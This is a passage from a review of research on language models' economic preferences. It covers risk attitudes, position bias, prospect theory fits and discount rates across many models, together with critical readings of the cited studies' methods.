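| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 0.005 | 0.162 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Closed | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Closed | 0.005 | 0.284 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.007 | 0.381 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
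| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 0.004 | 0.488 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Closed | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

All twelve estimates of β are positive, so every model is risk averse by this measure. The estimates differ enough to affect a client. For example, a portfolio might have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. If the standard deviation rose to 40%, the estimates imply that Qwen 3 14B would accept the extra risk only at an expected return of about 12.5%, and Gemma 2 only at about 17%.

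In a blog post on the paper, Buchanan (2026) describes the Qwen model's pattern of choices as "basically what a rational actor should do." This description is fair for how the model trades off return against risk. The tests, run in June 2026, used models that answer without reasoning first, all of which are now less capable than the strongest systems.

### When the order of the options decides

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity. When offered two identical portfolios, they nearly always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, because the client gets the same portfolio either way. Their appendix contradicts their claim that the bias appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same.

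The appendix reports how often the seven open models chose the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% of comparisons where the fitted formula rated the two portfolios as equally good.

Ministral 3's average bias towards the first option is 0.38 logits, which is larger than its estimated preference of 0.22 logits for the riskier portfolio on the sample menu. It would therefore tend to choose whichever portfolio came first. A seller who controls the order of a list could exploit this, at least when the options are close in value.

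### When a worse option changes the odds

Rodríguez explains that the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 from independence of irrelevant alternatives alone. This requirement isn't always sensible. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. The blue bus will mostly replace trips on the red bus, so the odds between the car and the red bus should change, which the requirement doesn't allow. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by adding a portfolio that is worse than both of the others, so nobody who likes return and dislikes risk has a reason to choose it.

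Within a single prompt, a language model can't violate the condition, because the odds between A and B depend only on their two logits. But adding a line about option C changes the prompt, which can change the logits for A and B and therefore the odds between them.

The scores are easier to interpret as changes in odds. If a model's score is *s*, the third option multiplies or divides the odds between A and B by roughly 2/*s* − 1. This factor is about 15 for Gemma 4, 6 for GPT-4o and 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 4 favours B on the sample menu by about 2,000 to 1, so it would still choose B almost every time even after a fifteenfold change in the odds. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the third option mainly changes the strength of a preference, and that this becomes visible only when the model is close to indifference.

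The scores also understate how much irrelevant options affect models with weak preferences. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score in the table, but its κ is so small that even a slight change in its odds represents a large change in utility. Dividing the disturbance by κ gives roughly five percentage points of expected return for Llama and two for Gemma 4, so the table's ranking is a poor guide to which model is less affected by irrelevant options.

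According to Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis*, the conditional logit is valid only when independence holds. The failures of independence don't directly undermine the estimates of β, because those estimates come from menus with two options. But the failures make it risky to use the estimates to predict what a model would choose from a list of twenty funds.

### How much the estimate depends on the wording

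Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open models with two other prompts. One listed the same figures in a compact format, and the other used different words, such as "select" instead of "choose". Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Ministral 3 had been the most risk-averse model in the study, but its β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with either new prompt, which is typical of the models tested.

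Llama 3.1 8B changed the most. Its β was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with the reworded one and 0.00015 with the compact one, which is almost no risk aversion. The highest value is about 60 times the lowest, whereas the twelve models differ from one another by a factor of less than four. Its original estimate was also less reliable than the other models', because only 200 of its 680 pairs of menus passed the paper's filters.

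The choice of menus affected the estimates much less. When Buchanan and Foster drew menus at random from the same grid, every open model's β stayed close to its original value. For at least some models, an estimate of risk aversion depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Installing a chosen risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster next asked whether a client could replace a model's default preference with her own. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, meaning they trained it further to adjust its parameters towards a specific goal. For each training menu, they calculated the logit gap that an investor with a chosen β would produce, then trained the model to bring its own gap closer to that figure. They also penalised it for favouring a position, answering with something other than a listed letter, or changing its odds when a worse option appeared.

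Buchanan and Foster trained one version to be almost neutral towards risk, with a target β of 0.0001, and another to be more risk averse, with a target of 0.0045. On menus that weren't in the training set, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their own standard errors put both just outside. The differences are too small to matter to an investor.

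The penalties were necessary. An earlier near-neutral version, trained only to match the logit gaps, also reached its target β, but it scored 0.61 on reflexivity and 0.36 on independence, compared with 0.99 and 0.95 with the penalties. A model can thus have the intended attitude to risk while its choices still depend on the order of the options.

This experiment is good evidence that the estimator works, since it recovered values that the researchers had put there. It is weaker evidence about what a client would get in practice, because the test menus had the same format as the training menus and Buchanan and Foster limit their claim to this kind of portfolio choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives a reason for caution about generalizing further. It reports a gap between utilities and behaviour in seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, even though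 the utilities fitted to some pairs of options predicted about 94% of choices between other pairs.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a letter. If those tokens include a sentence such as "B offers the better trade-off", the final logit gap mostly reflects that sentence. Much of the randomness in the choice comes from which line of reasoning the model happened to write. A researcher therefore has to sample many complete answers and count the choices, even if the model's weights are open. Buchanan and Foster say their method recovers "the default preference a model brings before it reasons", and they do not settle whether the model keeps that preference after reasoning.

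They also asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Risk aversion fell in two of them and rose in the other two. Position bias grew in all four, and in Qwen 3 8B it switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. Larger κ values account for part of this growth, but the bias also grew relative to κ.

Research on questions with correct answers suggests the opposite. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer among four positions in a general knowledge test. The accuracy of Qwen3-235B varied by 12.1 percentage points when it answered directly, and by 2.7 points when it was prompted to think step by step. Larger models were generally less affected by position, and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length was almost unaffected.

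These findings may be compatible. Reasoning can uncover the correct answer to a factual question, which gives the model a strong reason to choose it wherever it appears among the options. The model has no such reason to choose between two portfolios of nearly equal value, and Buchanan and Foster found that position mattered most in those cases. Model size could also explain the difference, since Buchanan and Foster's models were much smaller than the largest that Li and colleagues tested.

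The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes preferences more consistent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of an outcome, from least to most desirable, and compared each with the same alternative. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for six human-like biases with different limits on reasoning, and found that longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the biases in any model.

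The default may also influence the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an outside tool. They could often predict the decision from the model's internal activity, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision changed in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. If economic choices work the same way, a one-token measurement could still help predict what a reasoning model will choose, but these experiments didn't involve money or risk.

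## Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster found GPT-4o risk averse when it chose between portfolios. A year earlier, another team found the model almost perfectly risk neutral when it priced gambles. Both results can be right, because the model may behave differently when choosing than when pricing.

### Picking, splitting and pricing

Economists measure attitudes to risk in three main ways, and researchers have tried all three on language models. One is the lottery choice, in which the subject picks one gamble from a menu. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models a menu of six options, each with two equally likely payoffs. The safest pays 28 either way. The average payoff rises to 36 for the last two options, one of which pays 12 or 60 and the other 2 or 70. A risk-neutral subject is indifferent between those two, so a preference for the riskier one suggests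 a taste for risk.

In an investment split, the model chooses how much of a sum to put at risk. Ouyang and colleagues offered each model $10 and an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Each dollar invested earns 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral player would invest all $10, and investing less counts as caution.

The third task measures a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that someone finds as good as a gamble. A person is risk averse if that amount is below the gamble's average payoff, and risk seeking if it is above. A certainty equivalent gives a researcher more information than a single choice, but a model asked for a number may calculate one rather than express a preference.

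### Prospect theory and a worked example

One measure of risk aversion can't describe people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes them with three adjustments to expected value:

- Curvature: each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A gain of *x* has the value *x*^α, with α below 1. Losses have a similar exponent, so losing a second $100 hurts less than losing the first.
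- Loss aversion: a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain.
- Probability weighting: people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. A probability *p* gets the weight w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ below 1.

If all these parameters equal 1, the theory reduces to expected value. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates for people were 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ on gains, and 0.69 for γ on losses.

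*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a gamble that has a 90% chance of paying $100 and a 10% chance of paying nothing, which is worth $90 on average. A person with the median values gives the 90% chance a weight of 0.712, so the gamble's value to her is 0.712 × 100^0.88, or about 41. Her certainty equivalent is the sure amount *c* for which *c*^0.88 = 41, which is about $68. Curvature alone would have lowered it only to $89, so most of her caution comes from giving the 90% chance a weight well below 0.9.

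The same person would value a 10% chance of winning $100 at about $15, although it is worth only $10 on average. She would pay no more than about $75 to avoid a 90% chance of losing $100, although the average loss is $90. She would accept a coin toss that could lose her $100 only if she could win about $274. She is risk seeking in the first two gambles and risk averse in the third, although her parameters are the same in all three. A study that uses only likely gains would miss the risk seeking.

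### Prices from models with assigned personalities

Hartley and colleagues asked six models from 2024 for the certainty equivalents of 56 gambles, 15 times each, and fitted prospect theory to the answers. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Gemini 1.5 models had parameters close to 1. The smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku were less regular, with loss-aversion parameters (λ) of 0.74 and 1.19. No model's λ was close to the human estimate of 2.25.

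The researchers then assigned the models personalities using adjectives of varying strength. They focused mainly on Openness, which covers curiosity and imagination. More open people tend to take more risk with gains and less with losses. The table gives the correlations between the assigned level of Openness and the two fitted exponents, including those for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Positive correlations in both columns match the human pattern, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

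| Model | Exponent for gains | Exponent for losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 (n.s.) | −0.12 (n.s.) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 (n.s.) | −0.01 (n.s.) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 (n.s.) | −0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33 | −0.19 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51 | −0.32 |

The same instruction thus made some models more willing to take risks with gains and others less willing. A correlation also does not measure the size of a change. Claude 3 Sonnet went from risk averse to risk seeking for gains as its assigned Openness rose, while GPT-4o did not become risk seeking for gains at any level. In GPT-4o, none of the other four major personality traits had a significant effect on either exponent.

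Hartley and colleagues also report correlations for loss aversion, but these are hard to interpret because the gambles don't mix gains with losses. In such gambles, the loss-aversion parameter λ cancels out of the certainty equivalent.

The adjectives also include "intelligent" and "unintelligent", which psychologists usually place under Openness. A model playing an unintelligent person may misprice a gamble because it is imitating bad arithmetic, as Horton's models did when he described them as very bad at maths, rather than expressing an attitude to risk.

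### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States who faced the same gambles. Seven of the models were widely used systems such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another seven were open-weight models, and the remaining six were intermediate training stages of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The study used three pairs of options:

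- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4

The first option pays more on average in the first two pairs, and the second option pays more in the third. The difference in the first pair is only 36 cents. Ge and colleagues also presented every pair as losses, so the option that was better on average became the worse one. The person in the worked example would value the 80% chance of $5,000 at about $2,840, so she would take the sure $3,500. If the amounts were losses, she would choose the 80% chance of losing $5,000 over the sure loss of $3,500.

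The seven widely used systems split into two groups. The reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much as an expected-value maximiser would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational, had correlations below 0.5. Models within each group made very similar choices, and the open models split in the same way.

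Neither the conversational models nor the reasoning models behaved much like people. Of the seven models, Haiku came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. The conversational models changed their answers when the researchers swapped the options, described gains as losses or asked for an explanation, while the reasoning models mostly did not. People, like the reasoning models, were fairly steady when the order or the gain-loss framing changed, so a conversational model's inconsistency shouldn't be mistaken for a human trait.

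Some prompts replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Psychologists know that people choose differently when they learn odds from experience, and Ge and colleagues call their version of this effect the description-history gap. When given a history, every widely used model made choices that followed expected value less closely. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models. People given a history chose more like expected-value maximisers.

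A model that replies with one letter can't write out the arithmetic for a list of payoffs, so the conversational models may have misjudged the averages. If so, the gap reflects poor estimation rather than a different attitude to risk. Many models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the list wasn't the main obstacle.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models more rational, but asking for a mathematical explanation often reduced that gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 became less rational with either type of explanation. The study doesn't separate explanations written before the choice from those written afterwards, so some may be justifications that did not affect the choice.

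Ge and colleagues attribute the split mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. For example, the maths-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B chose far more consistently than the ordinary version. The Olmo models complicate this explanation. According to the paper's appendix, the developers built the conversational 7B version on an early stage of the reasoning version, yet it behaved like the other conversational models. Working out the averages before answering may therefore matter more than having learned how to do so.

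The fitted parameters need caution, as Ge and colleagues say. With stated odds, GPT-5.1 has a curvature exponent of 0.87, which suggests mild risk aversion, and Olmo 3 32B Think has 1.33, which suggests a taste for risk. But combined with each model's probability weighting in the formula, both exponents predict choosing the option with the higher average in every pair. The three pairs of gambles therefore can't distinguish these two attitudes from each other or from plain expected value. The division into two groups is more reliable because it comes directly from the choices.

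### Training for ethical behaviour

The 50 models that Ouyang and colleagues studied, most of them small open models available in January 2025, had no common attitude to risk. Each model rated its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the models' average ratings ranged from 0 to 8.11. The researchers repeated three of the tasks with stakes 10 and 100 times as large. For the choice between a stock fund and Treasury bonds, a model's rank at the original stakes explained 73% and 95% of the variation in ranks at the larger stakes. For the other two tasks, it explained between 45% and 64%, which is rather low for a risk persona that the researchers call "remarkably stable".

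The study first circulated in 2024 under the title *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, and its main claim is that ethical training makes models cautious. In the December 2025 version, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 178 short examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies. Few of these had anything to do with money. Mistral 7B changed the most:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
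| Amount invested out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Lottery menu (1 is safest, 6 is riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Share in a stock fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, a 10% rise in the ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8% fall in risk-taking. Ouyang and colleagues ran 500 trials per model, but the estimate depends on only five changes in ethics score. GPT-4o already scored above 90% on each principle and barely changed, so the slope depends heavily on Mistral. Among the wider set of models, safer models tended to be more cautious, but safety rank explained only about 9% of the variation in the two tasks the paper highlights.

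The training may also have changed something other than Mistral's attitude to risk. When told to love risk, the original model invested $8.16 of its $10. The fully trained version invested nothing, whether told to love risk, avoid it or be neutral. Without an instruction it invested $1.05, so telling it to love risk made it invest less. This looks more like a failure to respond to the question than caution. Mistral's score on a sentiment-recognition test also fell from 70% to 17%. Fine-tuning the same models on 178 examples unrelated to ethics would help to show how much of the effect comes from the ethical content.

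Ouyang and colleagues also had the Mistral versions read company earnings calls and forecast investment on a scale from −1 to 1. The average forecast fell from 0.124 before training to 0.001 after. They interpret the drop as excessive caution, but they scored "no information is provided" as zero, so a model that often declined to forecast would produce the same average.

### Where the direction depends on the task

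The studies' results are most consistent on loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated the loss-aversion coefficient λ for nine models and found values from 0.88 to 1.59. Like Hartley and colleagues' estimates, these are scattered around 1, so by default the models don't treat losses as much worse than gains. Prospect theory still fitted eight of the nine better than the alternatives, partly because the models preferred a sure payment to a gamble with the same average payoff. A model that follows expected value but breaks ties in favour of the safe option is slightly risk averse, which may explain some of the conflict between findings of risk neutrality and findings of risk aversion.

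Reasoning models are not this steady on every task. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that they gave very volatile answers to a questionnaire about risky activities. A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated odds, but it has no similar calculation for deciding whether to go skydiving. The consistency that Ge and colleagues measured may therefore come from calculation, which would not help a model advise a client about a risk without stated odds.

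*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) used less familiar tasks, in which a model flies a drone in uncertain wind, ranks the urgency of emergency patients or invests money. In each task, the model judges the danger before it acts, so the researchers can tell whether it accepts more danger or sees less of it. They couldn't tell this from how a model splits an investment alone. They report that only some models had consistent risk attitudes across the three tasks.

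### Does human-like caution have a human-like cause?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested whether models that bid like people also adjust their bids like people. They used the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of stopping at toss *n* is 1/2^*n* and the prize is $2^*n*, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff. The number of possible tosses has no limit, so the expected payoff is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play.

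Most of the 28 models also made small bids. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 gave finite bids, and the median was $10. The 28 models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all from spring 2026, and most ran with reasoning switched off.

Huang and colleagues then ended the game after at most 20 tosses, which makes the expected payoff $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid that amount. Since at least half had offered $10 or less for the original game, at least a dozen must have offered more for a game with the largest prizes removed. No consistent attitude to risk would produce that. When the prompt offered $10,000 and 100 plays, nearly half of the models bid $100 a play, which would commit all of their money.

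The study also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen models. Instruction tuning lowered the bid in 25 of 48 comparisons and raised it in five. This is consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that further training tends to make models look more cautious. But only 10 of 42 response patterns moved closer to the human one, and 30 stayed in the same category. The third pair is also weaker evidence, because its supposed base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, appears to be a release that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

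Telling a model to imagine it was human had a similarly limited effect. Of 112 patterns, the number classed as human-like rose from 13 to 27, and 73 did not change category.

"Human-like" here means that the change is in the direction suggested by earlier research on people, since Huang and colleagues didn't give their prompts to human subjects. The cause of people's low bids is also less clear than the comparison implies. With the median exponent of 0.88, curvature alone limits the value of the St. Petersburg game to about $16. Adding probability weighting in the form given above makes the value infinite again, because people overweight the tiny chances of enormous prizes. Prospect theory with these parameters therefore can't explain the low bids.

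The experiment is more convincing as evidence of how the models arrived at their bids. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned that sensible answers to such questions are small numbers. That would explain why a model bid $10 when the expected payoff was infinite, and so no guide to what to bid, then $21 when the rules made the payoff finite and the model could calculate it.

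## Choices between sooner and later rewards

A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated odds, but it can't calculate whether $50 today is better than $55 next month unless someone supplies an interest rate. Its choices between sooner and later rewards should therefore be better evidence of its default preferences than its choices between gambles, but only if they are consistent enough to imply a discount rate.

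### Three discount functions

A discount function converts a later payment into the immediate payment that someone would find equally good. Economists and psychologists mostly use three:

- Exponential: V = A / (1 + δ)^t, where A is the amount, t is the delay in years and δ is the yearly discount rate. Every extra year reduces the value by the same proportion.
- Hyperbolic: V = A / (1 + kD), where D is the delay in days and k is the hyperbolic rate. The first days of waiting reduce the value by a larger proportion than later ones.
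- Present-biased: a payment today keeps its full value, and any later payment is worth *b* × A / (1 + δ)^t, with *b* below 1. Not being immediate carries a penalty of its own, on top of ordinary discounting.

Suppose a woman finds $50 now and $55 in 30 days equally good. In the hyperbolic formula, 50 = 55 / (1 + 30k), so 1 + 30k = 1.1 and k is about 0.0033 a day. The exponential formula fits the same answer with a yearly rate of about 219%, which is 10% every 30 days, compounded over a year. The present-biased formula fits it with *b* = 0.91 and no other discounting.

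The formulas predict different things about her other choices. To give up $50 now for a payment in a year, she would need $111 under the hyperbolic formula, $159 under the exponential one and still only $55 under the present-biased one. If both original payments are delayed by 30 days, she would still value them equally under the exponential formula, but under the other two she would prefer $55 in 60 days to $50 in 30. Many people become more patient in this way when both payments are in the future, and researchers usually fit the hyperbolic curve to human choices.

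One answer can't identify the right formula, so researchers ask many questions with different amounts and delays. All three formulas assume that a larger later payment makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes it less attractive. Several language models have violated this assumption.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The tokens were an imaginary currency, so the researchers could ask the same question in 22 languages. The larger reward came 1 to 36 months after the smaller one and paid interest of 5 to 200% a year. Neither reward was immediate, so present bias could not affect the choice. GPT sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences, so Goli and Singh inserted a reply in which it agreed to take part.

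GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 16% of the time. GPT-4's rate rose to 34.5% when it had to explain its reasoning first. The rates also varied widely by language. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 37.2% of the time in Malay and 6.6% in Russian, while GPT-4 chose it 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. The ranking of the other languages differed considerably between the two models, and changed again when GPT-4 had to explain its reasoning.

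Some languages, including German and Mandarin, let speakers describe tomorrow's events in the present tense, and earlier research found that their speakers save and plan more. GPT-4 also discounted later rewards less in these languages. The 95% confidence interval for its yearly discount rate was 172 to 195%, compared with 195 to 221% in the others. When GPT-4 explained its reasoning first, the intervals were lower (121 to 137% and 130 to 147%) and overlapped, so the evidence for an effect of language is weaker in that format.

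All of these rates are high by human standards. Goli and Singh cite seven studies of people with similar delays, all of which estimated rates below 100%. When Goli and Singh replaced the tokens with US dollars, GPT-4's rate in English was 119%, compared with 4 to 30% in earlier dollar-based studies of people.

Raising the interest rate from 5 to 200% hardly changed how often GPT-3.5 chose to wait, so they didn't estimate a discount rate for it. They call its preferences lexicographic, meaning that the date settles the choice and the amount matters only when the dates are the same. But a strictly lexicographic chooser would never take the later reward, and GPT-3.5 took it in 22% of cases. When both rewards came on the same date, it picked the larger one only 74% of the time, so it may have been poor at comparing the amounts.

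The longer the extra delay, the more of GPT-4's explanation was about risk and uncertainty, which may help explain its impatience. If GPT-4 treated a distant payment as one that might never arrive, its discount rate partly measures that uncertainty. Tannira and Bettencourt make a similar argument about the apparent impatience of the poor. Goli and Singh conclude that asking GPT for its preferences directly could mislead researchers, but that researchers could use its explanations to form hypotheses to test on people.

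### When a longer wait needs a smaller premium

Later models have had similar trouble. In *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. One set of questions offered a choice between a smaller sum today and about $25, $55 or $85 after 7 to 180 days, such as $11 today or $25 later. A second set used seven pairs of amounts, ranging from $6 versus $7 to $40 versus $57. In half of this set's date pairs, even the sooner payment was two or four weeks away.

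They then fitted a curve for the probability of waiting:

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium

The premium is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one. For an orderly chooser, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so the premium that gives a 50% chance of waiting rises with the delay.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for longer waits. Most of the other models, including some that reason before answering, also did not show the expected rise in premiums with delay. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, whose premiums rose with delay whether or not reasoning was on, although switching it on changed their size.

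The prompt explicitly told the models to weigh the payoff against the waiting time. With reasoning on, the same Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely when Tak and colleagues gave it gambles. This fits the explanation that reasoning models look consistent about risk because they can calculate the answer, which they can't do for delayed rewards without a discount rate.

A discount rate fitted to inconsistent choices means little. Suppose a model accepts a 30-day wait only for a premium of at least 35%, but accepts a 90-day wait for 5% (these figures are invented). The hyperbolic formula gives a daily discount rate, k, of about 0.012 (0.35/30) for the first case and 0.0006 (0.05/90) for the second. The average of the two would be wrong for both delays, and would have been different if the researcher had tested other delays.

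If a model ignores the amounts and usually picks the earlier date, as GPT-3.5 did, statistical software will still fit a discount rate to its choices. That rate will be very high, and a reader who sees only that number will conclude that the model is extremely impatient. A better first check is whether the model waits more often when the premium for waiting rises and less often when the delay gets longer.

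### Telling a model to be patient

A model's default patience might not matter to a client who could tell it how patient to be. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested how well such instructions work on 12 models from six companies. Each model saw eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model gave the number of the first question in which it would wait.

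A model that answers "4" turns down 17 cents but would have taken 18, so for this three-week delay it values the later payment at 85 to 90% of its face value. This fraction is the discount factor, and a higher one means more patience.

Mazyaki and colleagues repeated the list after telling the model to be future-oriented, and again after telling it to be present-oriented. They call the difference between the two average discount factors the model's manipulability, which can be at most 0.33 under their scoring. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to that maximum. Some others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same prompt varied widely.

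A high score shows that the instruction controls the model's choice. This helps a client who knows what she wants, but it would equally help a lender or seller who could add a sentence to the prompt.

The score gives little information about how patient a model is by default, and the list is too coarse to measure that well. Anyone with a yearly discount rate below about 140% should start waiting at the second question, where the choice is between 19 and 20 cents, so the list can't distinguish someone who would wait for 5% a year from someone who would need 100%. The tiny stakes also make the results hard to compare with other studies, because people tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones.

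The two responsive models' patience also changed with the role in the prompt. They were more patient as a finance minister and less patient as a human living through a national disaster with scarce resources. Hanson's theory would predict the opposite effect of scarcity. But the disaster prompt also describes the future as very uncertain. Uncertainty, like a wait for payday, can make people want money early without changing their values. No model's patience varied with whether the prompt placed it in Iran, the United States or Europe.

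### Looking for patience inside a model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues tried to find and change what drives these choices inside a model. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that answers without reasoning first. It passes each prompt through 36 layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token.

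The analysis began with probes, which are simple classifiers, each trained on the activations of one layer to distinguish a short-term orientation from a long-term one. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. But a probe can find information that the model never uses in its answer.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested which components of the model affect its choice by running it on two prompts that led to different choices. They copied one component's activations from the first run into the second and checked whether the output changed. If it did, that component had helped to cause the choice. Repeating this for every component takes a lot of computing, so they also used a faster method that estimates each component's effect from the model's gradients.

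The methods agreed on layers 17 to 35, and the attention component of layer 24, which moves information from one position in the text to another, stood out. In these layers, the model represented deadlines in order of length, from seconds to centuries. A clear split between preferring the sooner and the later option appeared only over the few tokens between the user's message and the model's reply.

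This location is rough because it covers about half of the model. The region is also not specific to time, since a probe of layers 19 to 31 could detect with about 95% accuracy how reliable a multi-step chain of reasoning had been so far.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then steered the model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations. This worked best at layer 22, where it raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. That is equivalent to raising the chance of a long-term answer from 54%, the model's starting point, to 80%. Subtracting the direction made short-term answers more likely. The usable range was narrow, because the effect was largest at a strength of 50 and at 60 the quality of the text had declined.

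They describe the evidence for steering as suggestive. Buchanan and Foster could train a model to match a chosen level of risk aversion, but steering only pushes answers towards the long or the short term. A client who wanted her adviser to use a discount rate of 4% a year could not set that rate by steering.

### Two measurements that disagree

The same paper contains strong evidence that a model's patience depends on how researchers measure it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a sum today and a larger one later. For two Qwen models, they also raised or lowered the later sum in each question until the answer flipped, stopping at 20 times the immediate sum. The table converts each discount rate into the payment in 30 days that would be as good as $50 now.

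| Who and how | k per day | Payment in 30 days equal to $50 now |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $52.40 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $53.75 |
| People in the control group, questionnaire | 0.013 | $69.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, search for the flip (median) | 0.018 | $77.00 |
| Heroin patients, questionnaire | 0.025 | $87.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, search for the flip (mean) | 0.076 | $164.00 |

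Qwen3-4B discounts the future about a fifth as steeply as people do according to the questionnaire, but almost six times as steeply according to the mean from the search. The people answered only the questionnaire, so their results might also have been different in the search. The paper's claim that language models are several times more patient than humans depends on the questionnaire alone. Rios-Sialer and colleagues didn't run the search on Claude or Gemini, so the low discount rates for those models are also uncertain.

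Qwen3-4B became less patient when asked to think step by step, yet its mean k fell from 0.076 to 0.043 because the mean excludes questions where the search found no flip. The search found a flip in only 10 of the 27 questions, down from 26. In the other 17, the model took the immediate money even when the later sum was 20 times as large. In one case, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, citing "immediate needs". By contrast, GPT-4 waited more often in Goli and Singh's study when it explained its choices.

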